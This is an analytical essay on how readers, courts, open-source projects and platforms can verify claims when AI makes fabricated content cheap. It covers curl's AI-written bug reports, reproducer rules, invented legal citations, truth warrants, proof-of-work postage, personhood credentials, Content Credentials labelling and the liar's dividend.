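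Claims can also reach readers through sites they trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had been citing Pravda sites. A chatbot that rejects Pravda sites but accepts Wikipedia could then repeat a Pravda story and cite Wikipedia as its source.

How long this defence lasts depends on what counts as a good record. If it means having published many accurate articles, a forger can copy real news for a year, at about $1.30 per thousand articles, and then publish one lie. A record of being first to report things that others later confirm is much harder to build, because it requires someone at the scene or someone with inside knowledge, and AI supplies neither. A forger can still buy a struggling newspaper that has such a record, but that costs much more and works only until readers notice.

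### Signing sources

A source's track record is useful only if nobody else can impersonate the source. Digital signatures prevent that as long as the cryptography is secure, so a forger has to steal a newspaper's signing key, corrupt the newspaper or build a reputation from nothing.

Signatures are less useful for showing that sources are independent. Anyone can create a million keys in an afternoon, so a million signed statements could all come from one person. If an authority issues only one certificate to each person, the forger has to recruit or bribe real people, which is expensive. But witnesses also have to identify themselves to the authority, and some will have good reasons not to.

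Even honest, well-known sources with secure keys may not be independent. For example, five newspapers can each sign an article that repeats the same ministry statement. A reader who started at odds of 1 to 9 and trusts the ministry only as much as each source in the earlier example should put the chance that the statement is true at 25% after reading all five articles, the same as after reading one.

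## Can the burden be moved to the person making the claim?

A reader who is still at 25% after five articles can look for more sources, or can decline to believe the ministry until it produces evidence. People who deal with strangers' claims all day often ask for evidence, which works best when the evidence is hard to fake and quick to check. Where there is no such evidence, they can ask the speaker to put up money and lose it if the claim is false.

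### A flood of bug reports

curl is a free program that other software uses to transfer data over the internet, with billions of installations. Until the end of January 2026 the project paid people who reported security flaws in it. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes how this worked when three or four reports came in each week. Daniel Stenberg leads the project, and seven experienced maintainers shared the job of assessing reports, which took anything from hours to several days each. Most reports did not identify a real security problem.

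Language models then made it possible to write plausible reports with almost no effort. Stenberg's slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one that named a faulty function that did not exist, a crash that never happened and a debugging session that was made up. An expert still had to spend time finding out that these details were false.

Stenberg tried several ways to stop this. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, he first added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and then nobody did. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The question and the bans failed because they were easy to get around, and in the end curl stopped paying for reports.

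*curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) noted in February that the number of reports had then fallen substantially. By April it had risen again, to about double the 2025 rate, but the junk had almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as before AI.

Ending the rewards probably helped, because junk reports could no longer earn money. But maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, which still pays rewards, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Better AI tools therefore seem to explain much of the improvement.

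### Asking for a demonstration

Other organisations kept paying but required stronger evidence. GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, pays the public between $250 and $10,000 for reporting a flaw, depending on its severity. Since May, GitHub has treated a report as incomplete unless it includes a working demonstration of what an attacker could do. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) introduced a similar rule for Firefox in March. A report now earns a reward only if it includes a simple test case that Mozilla's staff can reproduce.

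A test case, or *reproducer*, is usually a short program or a specially made file that the maintainer runs against a clean copy of the software. For memory errors, they can use a version built with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program and prints a report as soon as the program touches memory it shouldn't. A language model can easily write a convincing description of a crash, but the description won't make the maintainer's copy crash. As with a formal proof, the person making the claim does the searching and the checker runs a command.

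The maintainer still has to do some reading, because a reproducer may crash due to a mistake in its own code. Running a stranger's program is also risky unless it is isolated from the rest of the computer. But checking and isolating the reproducer are small jobs compared with searching the software for a flaw that may not exist.

A demonstration also doesn't show that the flaw matters. In November 2026 curl received 45 findings from an Anthropic service that scans open-source software with AI. Each came with a reproducer. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

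| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the last one's advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The 36 ordinary bugs were real faults, but it took people who knew how programmers use curl to decide that they weren't security problems. Many faults found by AI occur only after a sequence of commands that nobody would use in practice.

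Making a reproducer used to be a complicated part of the reporter's work, but Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that "now it's just a prompt or two". In October curl had a spell of about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That is roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier. Good reports also take longer to assess than junk. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a software company, in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

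Requiring people to demonstrate the flaw they report screens out false reports, because a forger still can't demonstrate a flaw that doesn't exist. It reduces the total work, N × C, much less when AI can find thousands of real but trivial flaws.

Projects have responded by rationing attention. Since July, GitHub has let people without a good record send only four reports while they establish one. It also pays proven researchers $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, compared with $10,000 for others. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October curl would handle all but the most serious reports in public, so that more people could share the work. The drawback is that attackers can read about those flaws before a fix is available.

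Apple has made the importance of some flaws quick to check too. Apple (2025) built "Target Flags", an idea borrowed from hacking competitions, into its operating systems. Each flag corresponds to a particular ability, such as running the attacker's own code, and a researcher who captures it has demonstrated that ability. A program can verify the captured flag, and the flag determines the size of the reward. This works because Apple decided in advance which abilities matter, whereas curl's maintainers have to make that judgement again for each strange combination of settings that an AI model tries.

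### Citations in court filings

A lawyer who cites an earlier case claims that the case exists and that it supports the argument. Checking that it exists takes seconds, because the citation gives its location in the published records. A forger can't add a decision to those records, so an invented case goes undetected only if nobody looks it up.

Often nobody checks the citations in a legal document before it reaches the court. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public database that listed 2,292 court cases with invented or suspect AI content by November 2026. In one of them, a law firm's AI tool produced nine citations, eight of them fictitious, and the court sanctioned three lawyers.

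Checking the second claim means reading at least part of the decision. Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice* describes an appeal in which a woman without a lawyer cited eleven cases that did not exist and misrepresented others that did. A database search would catch the eleven fake cases but not the misrepresentations.

The court in that case was the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver. In September 2026 it proposed requiring anyone who files a document prepared with generative AI to certify that a human has checked it. According to InternetUA, the check covers whether each source exists, the quotations are accurate and the legal analysis is sound. The rule applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves, and penalties can include fines and dismissal of the appeal. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human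 fact-check rule* that the court had adopted the rule by late November. Connecticut's state courts have introduced a similar requirement, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

Lawyers already had a duty to check their filings, as the Tenth Circuit's clerk acknowledged. The Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers argued that the existing rules were enough. Their argument has some merit, because a careless lawyer can sign a certificate without checking the filing, but the new rule does add a named person who can't later blame the software.

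Having the person who files a brief check its citations can also avoid duplicate work. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes ten minutes to check, the filer spends five hours on work a careful lawyer would do anyway. Otherwise, the opposing lawyer and the judge's staff might each spend five hours checking the same cases.

### Can software check the second claim?

A court could make that part easier by requiring lawyers to quote the passage they rely on with each citation. A program could then confirm that the passage appears in the decision, leaving only the question of whether it supports what the lawyer wrote.

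GauntletScore is designed to answer this kind of question. It splits a claim into parts and puts closed questions about each part to two AI models from different companies. It adds a third model unless the first two are both confident that the document supports the claim. It counts a contradiction only when two models agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells GauntletScore, tested it on 29,320 claims, each paired with a document to check it against. Averaged over the benchmark's 11 datasets, it accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. Its overall score matched that of the best single model.

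Suppose a brief has 30 citations, of which 27 support the argument and three don't. At those rates the software would flag about seven, and only two of the seven would be real problems. A clerk would have seven passages to read instead of 30, but would miss a bad citation in most briefs like this one. (The chance of catching all three is 0.772³, or 46%.)

The results might be worse on real filings, because the test documents were mostly things like news articles and web pages, not court decisions. In one set, where long news articles came with summaries that were mostly right, the software caught only 33 of 57 unsupported claims. A lawyer's slightly exaggerated account of a decision is probably closer to those summaries than to an outright invention. The test also supplied the document each time, so it didn't measure whether the software can find the right document, or whether the document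 is true.

The person filing the brief is the natural one to run such a check. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 test in which the newest models from four leading AI companies had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a document they were given, so even an honest lawyer who uses AI needs the check. A dishonest lawyer could use the same software to reword a misleading sentence until it passes. Both still risk a fine or a lost case.

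### Why a signal has to cost liars more

The economist Michael Spence worked out when such a threat, or any other cost, makes a claim credible. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), he imagines two kinds of worker, whose work is worth 1 and 2 to an employer who can't tell them apart. A year of education costs the less able worker 1 and the more able one only ½, because studying comes more easily to the more able one. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. That much education would raise either worker's pay by 1, but it would cost the less able worker 1.5 and the more able one 0.75, so only the more able one gets it. Employers can then tell the two apart, even if the education taught nothing useful.

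If being believed is worth b, the condition is

cost to the honest < b < cost to the dishonest.

A signal can be expensive and still fail to separate liars from honest people. If a website charged everyone $500 to post a claim, anyone who expected to gain more than $500 would post, whether or not the claim was true. On Freelancer.com, tailored proposals stopped predicting good work when language models made them equally easy for every applicant to write.

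A deposit can satisfy the condition because the honest speaker usually gets it back. Suppose a lie earns its teller $1,000 and there is a 20% chance that someone challenges it and a judge finds it false. If the speaker has put up a stake S, lying costs 0.2 × S on average. It stops paying when

0.2 × S > $1,000, so S > $5,000.

If the liar keeps the gain even when caught, the stake has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught. For a $1,000 gain and a 2% chance, the speaker would have to put up more than $50,000. At a 20% chance, the stake would have to exceed $5,000. If being caught also cancels the gain, the liar earns the $1,000 only 80% of the time, and anything over $4,000 is enough.

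Judges also sometimes reject true claims. If an honest speaker has a 1% chance of losing the stake, a $5,000 deposit costs them $50 on average, plus the inconvenience of tying up the money. If being believed is worth $1,000 to them too, any stake between $5,000 and $100,000 will deter liars but not honest speakers. That range shrinks as the judge gets worse, and disappears if true claims lose as often as false ones.

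### Truth warrants and truth bounties

Marshall Van Alstyne, an economist at Boston University, has proposed using such deposits online, which he calls *truth warrants*. A speaker who wants to be believed can attach money to a claim. Anyone who thinks the claim is false can pay a smaller fee to challenge it, and a jury of other users decides. If the jury finds the claim false, the challenger gets the money.

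*Truth Bounties* (2024), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert, applies a similar idea to news. A publisher would offer a reward to anyone who could prove a story false before a neutral tribunal. Readers could then judge a story partly by the size of its bounty. A large reward gives people a reason to look for mistakes, but an unclaimed one is some evidence for the story only if they have also had the time and the means to look.

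Under both proposals, the judge has to examine only the claims that somebody challenges. If a professional verdict costs $240 and people challenge one claim in 50, the average cost is $4.80 per claim. But both the judge and the challenger still need evidence.

### What the experiments found

*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) reports a test in a simulated online shop. Each of 250 Americans played up to seven rounds as a buyer, choosing among seven products, all advertised as high quality. All buyers saw each seller's ratings, and half also saw whether the seller had put up a warrant, which a cheated buyer could claim.

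A warrant raised a product's sales by 0.31 units per round, while an extra point of net rating raised them by 0.16. Warranted products also made their first sale about 3.3 rounds sooner. The paper describes warrants as almost twice as effective as ratings, but that compares a warrant with a single rating point. A lead of several points over a rival could give a seller a larger advantage than a warrant would.

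Some of the benefit came at other sellers' expense. In the shop with warrants, products without one sold 0.19 fewer units per round than products in the ordinary shop. Compared with the ordinary shop, an unrated seller's warranted product sold only 0.12 more units and made its first sale about 1.8 rounds sooner.

The prices in the game are a good illustration of how the incentives work. A low-quality product cost 2 to make and a high-quality one cost 6. They sold for 10, or for 12 with a warrant, and a seller caught lying lost a stake of 8:

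| What the seller does | Profit on a sale |
|---|---|
| Sells low quality as high, no warrant | 8 |
| Sells high quality with a warrant | 6 |
| Sells high quality, no warrant | 4 |
| Sells low quality as high, with a warrant | 2 |

By the paper's formula, the stake should have been more than 10, since a seller who lied under a warrant still made 2 with a stake of 8. But the same seller could have made 6 honestly, so 8 was enough to make honesty the better choice among warranted sales. Lying without a warrant was the most profitable option. A voluntary system therefore deters liars only if buyers avoid claims without a warrant.

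The experiment can't show whether warrants make people more honest, because the sellers were programs following fixed strategies. The judge also always ruled correctly, which no real jury would do. According to the draft, false claims fell, but an unfinished note beside that sentence calls for statistical testing. Buyers as a group did slightly worse with warrants. Total sales were 11.4% lower, mainly because warranted goods cost 20% more and buyers had no extra money. Some buyers also lost money by challenging true claims.

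Nichols's dissertation, *Truth warrants* (2025), tested the idea on people deciding which social media posts to share. In three large studies, participants shared better-quality news when they had the option of taking financial responsibility for its accuracy. They paid more attention to true headlines. They were also less inclined to share false news when sharing it was rewarding and they had no money at stake, which suggests that warrants may work partly by reminding people to think about accuracy. That would be useful with ordinary users, but not with professional forgers, who have already thought about accuracy.

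### Who judges, and who can afford to lie?

For many important claims, a judge has little evidence, so the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a warrant says that a minister took a bribe in a parked car. If the challenger has to prove the claim false, a liar's chance of being caught is close to zero, because nobody can show that the meeting never happened, and no affordable stake is large enough to deter the lie. If the speaker has to prove it true, a genuine witness with no recording loses the deposit. Warrants are better suited to claims that some record will settle, such as what a contract says or how a minister voted.

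Even with good evidence, the jury could be biased or under pressure from the platform. Using several independent juries and publishing their reasons would help. Platforms could also decline to offer warrants on subjects where juries often disagree. Fewer claims would then carry the label, but the label would be more useful because readers could rely on it more.

A vague claim such as "the minister is corrupt" is much harder to judge than a specific one such as "the minister received $20,000 from this company on 3 May." A speaker could put money behind a narrow, true statement and surround it with false insinuations. The website would have to display the exact sentence under warrant separately from the rest of the post. Readers might still trust the rest because of the warrant, much as they might believe a false caption because the photograph is correctly signed.

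A government willing to pay $1 million to spread a rumour won't be deterred by the risk of losing $5,000. At a 20% chance of being caught, only a stake above $5 million would deter it, and very few honest speakers could afford that. The stake goes to whoever exposes the lie, so a large stake on a false claim should attract more people to investigate it. If that raised the chance of being caught from 20% to 90%, the same $5,000 stake would cost a liar $4,500 on average instead of $1,000. This might stop a small-time swindler but not a government, which could also lie without a warrant.

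An honest person with no savings can't put up $5,000 either. If readers learned to ignore claims without money behind them, that person would be worse off. A newspaper, charity or insurer could put up the stake instead. But an insurer would want to know whether the claim was true before setting a price, so someone would still have to check claims one at a time. Credit from people who know the speaker may be cheaper, since they have already done some of that checking.

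Finally, a warrant makes a false claim more believable until someone challenges it. Suppose the label triples what a lie earns, from $1,000 to $3,000. At a 20% chance of being caught, the stake then has to be above $15,000 to make lying unprofitable. A lie told the evening before an election can also sway voters before any jury meets. Platforms could hold back the label for a few days, but then it wouldn't help honest people reporting breaking news. They could instead show how long the claim has been open to challenge, which would help readers judge how far to trust the label, but only if they notice it.

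### Postage paid in computing time

Requiring payment is awkward for small, everyday messages. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested instead that the sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle before sending an email. The puzzle would be based on the message, the recipient and the date. The recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly and discard any email without one.

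Hashcash, which Adam Back introduced in 1997, shows how such a puzzle can work. The sender's computer adds a number to some details of the email, hashes the result and tries different numbers until the hash starts with, say, 20 zeros in binary. That takes about a million attempts on average, but the recipient can check the answer with one hash. Each extra zero doubles the sender's average work without adding to the recipient's.

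If each email requires a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve, one computer can send at most 8,640 emails a day. Someone who writes 20 emails a day wouldn't notice, but a spammer would need more than 11,000 computers to send a hundred million a day.

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that requiring senders to solve a computational puzzle for each email would fail to stop spam, because many spammers send from other people's computers, which they have infected with malicious software. The owners of those computers supply the processing time and pay for the electricity, while honest bulk senders have to use their own machines. If each puzzle took ten seconds, a charity with 100,000 newsletter subscribers would have to run one computer for more than 11 days to email them all. Laurie and Clayton concluded that no single level of difficulty would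 stop spammers without also stopping a substantial number of legitimate senders. In Spence's terms, the signal may be easier for dishonest senders to produce than for honest ones.

Dwork and Naor anticipated part of this by including a shortcut for approved bulk senders. In *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006), Debin Liu and Jean Camp proposed making the puzzles harder for senders with a bad record and easier for those with a good one. That could help, but it relies mostly on the reputation system to tell good senders from bad, and a forger can try to cheat that system instead.

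Postage is even less useful against false articles. Ten seconds on a processor that rents for 5 cents an hour costs about 0.014 cents, which would add roughly a tenth to the cost of one of Grok's articles. The postage is also the same whether the article is true or false. A puzzle hard enough to add a dollar would take 20 hours of computing, and honest writers would have to wait that long too.

### One account for each person

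Bans failed at curl because a banned person could open a new account for free. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, proposes that a trusted organisation, such as a government, give each person at most one digital credential. A website could ask visitors to prove that they hold one, and zero-knowledge proofs would let them do so without revealing who they are. Each person would have a different pseudonym on each website, so websites couldn't combine their records about that person. But each website could still recognise a returning person and limit them to one account.

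This makes fake accounts cost money, and better language models don't lower that cost. If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, 500 accounts would cost a forger $10,000 instead of almost nothing, and the forger would need new credentials after every ban. Stolen credentials might be cheaper. The limit also weakens if websites accept credentials from several issuers, since one person could then get one from each. People who can't or won't get a credential would need another way to get access.

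A credential shows only that a person is behind the account. That person may be lying or copying every word from a chatbot. If 500 credentialed accounts say that a hospital turned patients away, a reader can be more confident that 500 people were involved, but not that they were all at the hospital or that nobody paid them.

A bug-reporting programme might still benefit from being able to enforce a limit of four reports per newcomer, which would stop one person from sending 400 under a hundred names. But the limit would do little about reports from hundreds of different people who have each asked an AI model to examine the same code and found something slightly wrong with it.

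## Do people and platforms use cheap checks when they have them?

curl's maintainers read security reports because it is their job. Someone scrolling through a social media feed has no such duty and may spend only a second or two on each picture. Software can check a signature almost instantly, but this does nothing for the person scrolling unless the platform keeps the signature, runs the check and shows the result. The reader then has to notice the result, understand it and believe it.

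The losses at each step multiply. As a made-up example, suppose a platform shows the record for 60% of signed pictures, half of readers notice it, and 70% of those understand it. The check then helps 21% of the time, however strong the cryptography is.

### Showing people where a picture came from

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 595 people in the US and UK rated nine posts, seven with pictures and two with videos, in an imitation of Twitter's feed. Three of the five researchers worked at Adobe or the BBC, which both helped develop Content Credentials. Participants rated how much they trusted each item and how far they agreed with a claim about it, both on a five-point scale. They then rated the same posts again, this time with an icon on each that opened its signed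 history.

The histories helped most with composites (fakes made by combining several pictures), reducing agreement with false claims about them by 0.8 to 0.9 points. As expected, they helped less when a genuine picture had a false caption.

For about half of the participants, every record was intact. The others saw some records marked "incomplete" or "invalid". A record is incomplete if, for example, someone edited the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA, and invalid if someone has tampered with it. The researchers deliberately didn't explain these terms, because platforms often introduce new labels without explaining them. The table shows how much agreement with the claim changed once participants could see the records:

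| Record | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, in a feed where all were intact | +0.02 | −0.35 |
| Intact, in a feed where some were not | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

A good provenance record did little to raise trust in honest posts, but a faulty one lowered it considerably, by 0.53 points when the record was incomplete and by 1.14 when it was invalid. Participants seem to have taken a faulty record as a sign that something was wrong with the picture.

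The figure for true claims with incomplete records comes from a single news article. But agreement fell by 0.43 points more among people who saw that article with an incomplete record than among those who saw it with an intact one, so rating the article twice doesn't fully explain the drop. This matters for newspapers because an honest picture editor can make a record incomplete by using the wrong program.

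The effects would probably be smaller in real feeds, because Feng and colleagues told participants about the icon beforehand and asked them to evaluate each post. Most people on a social network neither learn about such an icon in advance nor evaluate each post. The team tried 18 versions of the icon and its wording and found no clear difference between them. Participants asked for something they could understand at a glance.

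### Labels that say "AI-generated"

An AI label is easier to understand at a glance, but people can infer too much from it. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the US and EU to judge whether news posts were true. Both true and false claims appeared with AI-made and human-made pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

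When a false claim came with an AI-made picture, labeling the picture raised the chance that participants rejected the claim from 82.1% to 84.9%. But participants in the groups with labels were less willing to believe true claims with AI-made pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures, which usually had no label. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

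The team measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones with the score

d′ = z(H) − z(FA),

where H is the share of true claims that a person judges true, FA is the share of false claims that the person judges true, and z converts each share into standard deviations. A person who is guessing scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, this is the difference between getting about 59% and 58% of the claims right.

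The loss is tiny and only just reached statistical significance. It also depends on the mix of posts. If nearly all AI-made pictures on a real feed came with false claims, distrusting labelled posts would work better than it did in the experiment. But the extra belief in unlabelled falsehoods is more serious, because a forger who removes the mark from an AI-made picture may benefit from the labels on other people's pictures.

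AI labels on text have had mixed effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on a representative sample of UK adults. The label made people think an article was less accurate but had few other effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The messages were about equally persuasive whether participants were told that an AI or a human expert had written them, or were told nothing.

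That seems reasonable for an argument, because learning who wrote it doesn't make it any better or worse. But a picture of an explosion is evidence of the explosion only if a camera took it. An AI label therefore gives a reader more reason to doubt a news photograph than to doubt an argument about college sports.

More detailed labels might prevent some of the confusion. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a prototype feed in which creators can say why they used AI and mark the parts of a picture that it changed. Fifteen viewers used this information to judge posts, but approving of a disclosure didn't consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. The study is too small to show how the public would react, but these viewers were right to judge the disclosure separately from the picture's content.

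Creators also have a reason not to label their use of AI. One creator interviewed for LeeYouk had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout and hadn't disclosed it. The creator worried that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. LeeYouk also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people lost trust in someone who disclosed using AI. Voluntary labelling therefore penalises honest users, and dishonest users can avoid the penalty by not disclosing.

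### Do platforms keep and show the records?

Platforms could avoid this problem by reading the marks that AI companies put in their files. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, 2025) tested this in October 2025 with a video from OpenAI's Sora. The file's Content Credentials stated that AI had made it. All eight platforms removed the credentials, and only YouTube showed viewers a notice. Viewers had to click to see it in the video's description, and it called the clip "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI.

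Larger tests have found that platforms are improving, though unevenly. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms in autumn 2025 and repeated the test with new material in March 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms in September 2026.

| Test | What the testers posted | What the platforms labelled |
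|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 uploads |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | From 14% of images on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on 4 platforms, 59 uploads in all | 36 (61%) |

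Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images in Indicator's second test but 14 of 17 files in September. X labelled 7 of 17. The testers used different tools and platforms, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

Whether a file gets a label depends heavily on which marks the platform looks for. In the March test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise some Meta AI images that Instagram did, which Meta's tool had marked using a different metadata field. In September, Google's Gemini was the only one of the ten tools whose files all four platforms labelled.

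Even when a platform adds a label, readers may not see it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of the AI labels on Instagram appeared on the post itself, with the rest in the description. When the team downloaded their own uploads, most of the original marks were gone, although Google's and OpenAI's detectors could still find their own companies' marks. So someone who reposts a downloaded file on another site often passes it on without its credentials.

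Those uploads were an easy test, because nobody had tried to hide that AI had made the files. The team also examined 400 posts already on the platforms, found by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. The deepfakes in the whole sample, which also included posts found with AI-related search terms, had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fakery, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

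Reading a manifest costs a platform almost nothing, so cost doesn't explain why so many labels are missing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Platforms may also have a commercial reason not to label posts, since people engaged less with posts labelled as AI in studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite.

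Some platforms are now doing more to label AI content. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (The News International, 2026). In November, X was testing a way to detect and tag posts that may be AI-made, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026).

But these efforts mostly identify AI-made content. A photographer who signs a genuine picture also needs the platform to show that it is signed. In Young and colleagues' examples from February 2026, LinkedIn automatically put an icon on a picture with Content Credentials, and readers could select the icon to see the picture's history. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the uploader chose to add one.

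### Governments and broadcasters that sign their own work

Some organisations have started signing what they publish without waiting for platforms to display the signatures. On 6 October 2026 the UK's Government Communications service announced a trial of Content Credentials on some of its digital content. The service wants the public, journalists and fact-checkers to be able to confirm that an item came from the government and that nobody has misleadingly altered it.

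Readers can do this by uploading the file to a free tool such as Adobe's Inspect. A journalist with a suspicious video might well make the effort. An ordinary reader who sees the video on a social network would have to know about the trial and find a copy that still has its credentials.

A trial that covers only some content also can't expose a fake by its lack of credentials. If a video of a minister has none, it may be a forgery or a genuine video that the government didn't sign. If the government signed everything it published and kept the originals on its website, a journalist could safely treat any supposed official video without a signed original as unconfirmed. Applying that rule would take little effort, however realistic the fake was. But it wouldn't help with a leaked recording of the minister, because it covers only official statements.

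Broadcasters have a harder job because their footage passes through more equipment. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, reports on a media provenance summit held in Tokyo that October. Broadcasters want to keep the provenance record intact "glass to glass", from the camera's lens to the viewer's screen. Sony released the first video camera with C2PA support in 2025, and Adobe's Premiere editing program supports the standard, but specialised news-editing systems don't. Japanese broadcasters also can't yet send the credentials over the air to television sets.

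Kodera recommends that broadcasters measure how many credentials survive their production process. This is sensible, given how much an incomplete record lowered trust in an honest news article in Feng's experiment. A broadcaster that signs footage at the camera but breaks the record during editing could be worse off than one that never signed.

The article links the wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster to a change in C2PA's purpose. People once hoped the standard would help them spot fakes. AI-made video is now so hard to tell from real footage that broadcasters more urgently need to prove their own footage is genuine. A signature can do that without anyone having to identify every fake in circulation, which a broadcaster covering a war couldn't do.

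### What the law requires, and from when

The EU divides responsibility among the companies that provide AI systems, the people who use them and the platforms that spread the results. Under the AI Act, providers must put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must visibly disclose that it was made with AI, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity, an exception that probably covers many social media users.

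Platforms come under another law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections and public health. The Act suggests prominent labels on deepfakes as one measure but doesn't require them. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) argues that it matters who triggers a label and how people interpret it, as well as whether an item has one.

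California's AI Transparency Act relies more on platforms and cameras. The state passed it in 2024 and amended it in October 2025, setting separate start dates for different groups:

| Who | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Machine-readable marks from 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Hidden marks in images, video and audio, an optional visible label and a free detection tool, from 2 August 2026 |
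| People who publish deepfakes | Visible disclosure from 2 August 2026, except for personal use | No duty under this Act |
| Large platforms | Duty to reduce systemic risks, with labels as one option | Detect and display standard provenance data, and don't knowingly remove it, from 1 January 2027 |
| Camera and phone makers | No duty to sign pictures | Offer provenance marking, switched on by default, in devices produced for sale from 1 January 2028 |

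California's rule against removing provenance data addresses the problem the Post's reporters found in 2025. It could help honest photographers as well as people trying to spot AI-generated content, because it also covers records showing that a camera took a picture. But it applies only to data that follows a widely adopted standard, and only as far as keeping the data is technically feasible. Platforms and regulators will probably disagree about what is feasible when a site compresses every uploaded picture.

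Neither law does much to stop a determined forger. California's duties for AI providers apply only to systems with more than a million monthly users, so a forger can use a smaller one. From 2027, websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer ones that don't add the required marks. That will make such models harder to find, but it won't affect the copies people already have.

### When crying "fake" works

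In a 2019 article on deepfakes, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. A politician caught on a genuine video can call it fake, which takes almost no effort and doesn't require a reversal attack.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing real scandals as false in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a real political scandal from either text or video, and some then read a made-up response in which the politician called the story false. When the scandal was reported in text, the denial raised support for the politician and worked better than apologising or staying silent. It mostly failed when participants had seen a video.

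Video's advantage may be smaller now, because the experiments took place before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence. Michigan Public (2025) reports that experts consider the problem more acute than ever since OpenAI released the Sora app. Ferrara points out that suspicion can be rational when fakes are common, even though it leads people to reject some genuine evidence. Repeating the experiments with today's audiences would show how much of the advantage is left.

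A signature should make a genuine video harder to dismiss, but no published experiment seems to have tested this directly. In Feng and colleagues' study, an intact record raised agreement with true claims by at most 0.2 points. But nobody in that study was calling the posts fake, so participants may have had few doubts for the record to remove. A signature would probably matter more to a judge or newspaper editor, who has a reason to examine it, than to a politician's loyal supporters.

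Signing can also make unsigned footage easier to dismiss. Suppose a viewer starts out thinking that a video is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and that 1% of fakes have a valid camera signature. What the viewer should believe after checking for a signature depends on how many genuine videos have one:

| Genuine videos with a signature | Chance the video is genuine, if signed | Chance the video is genuine, if unsigned |
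|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 50% |
| 50% | 98% | 34% |
| 90% | 99% | 9% |

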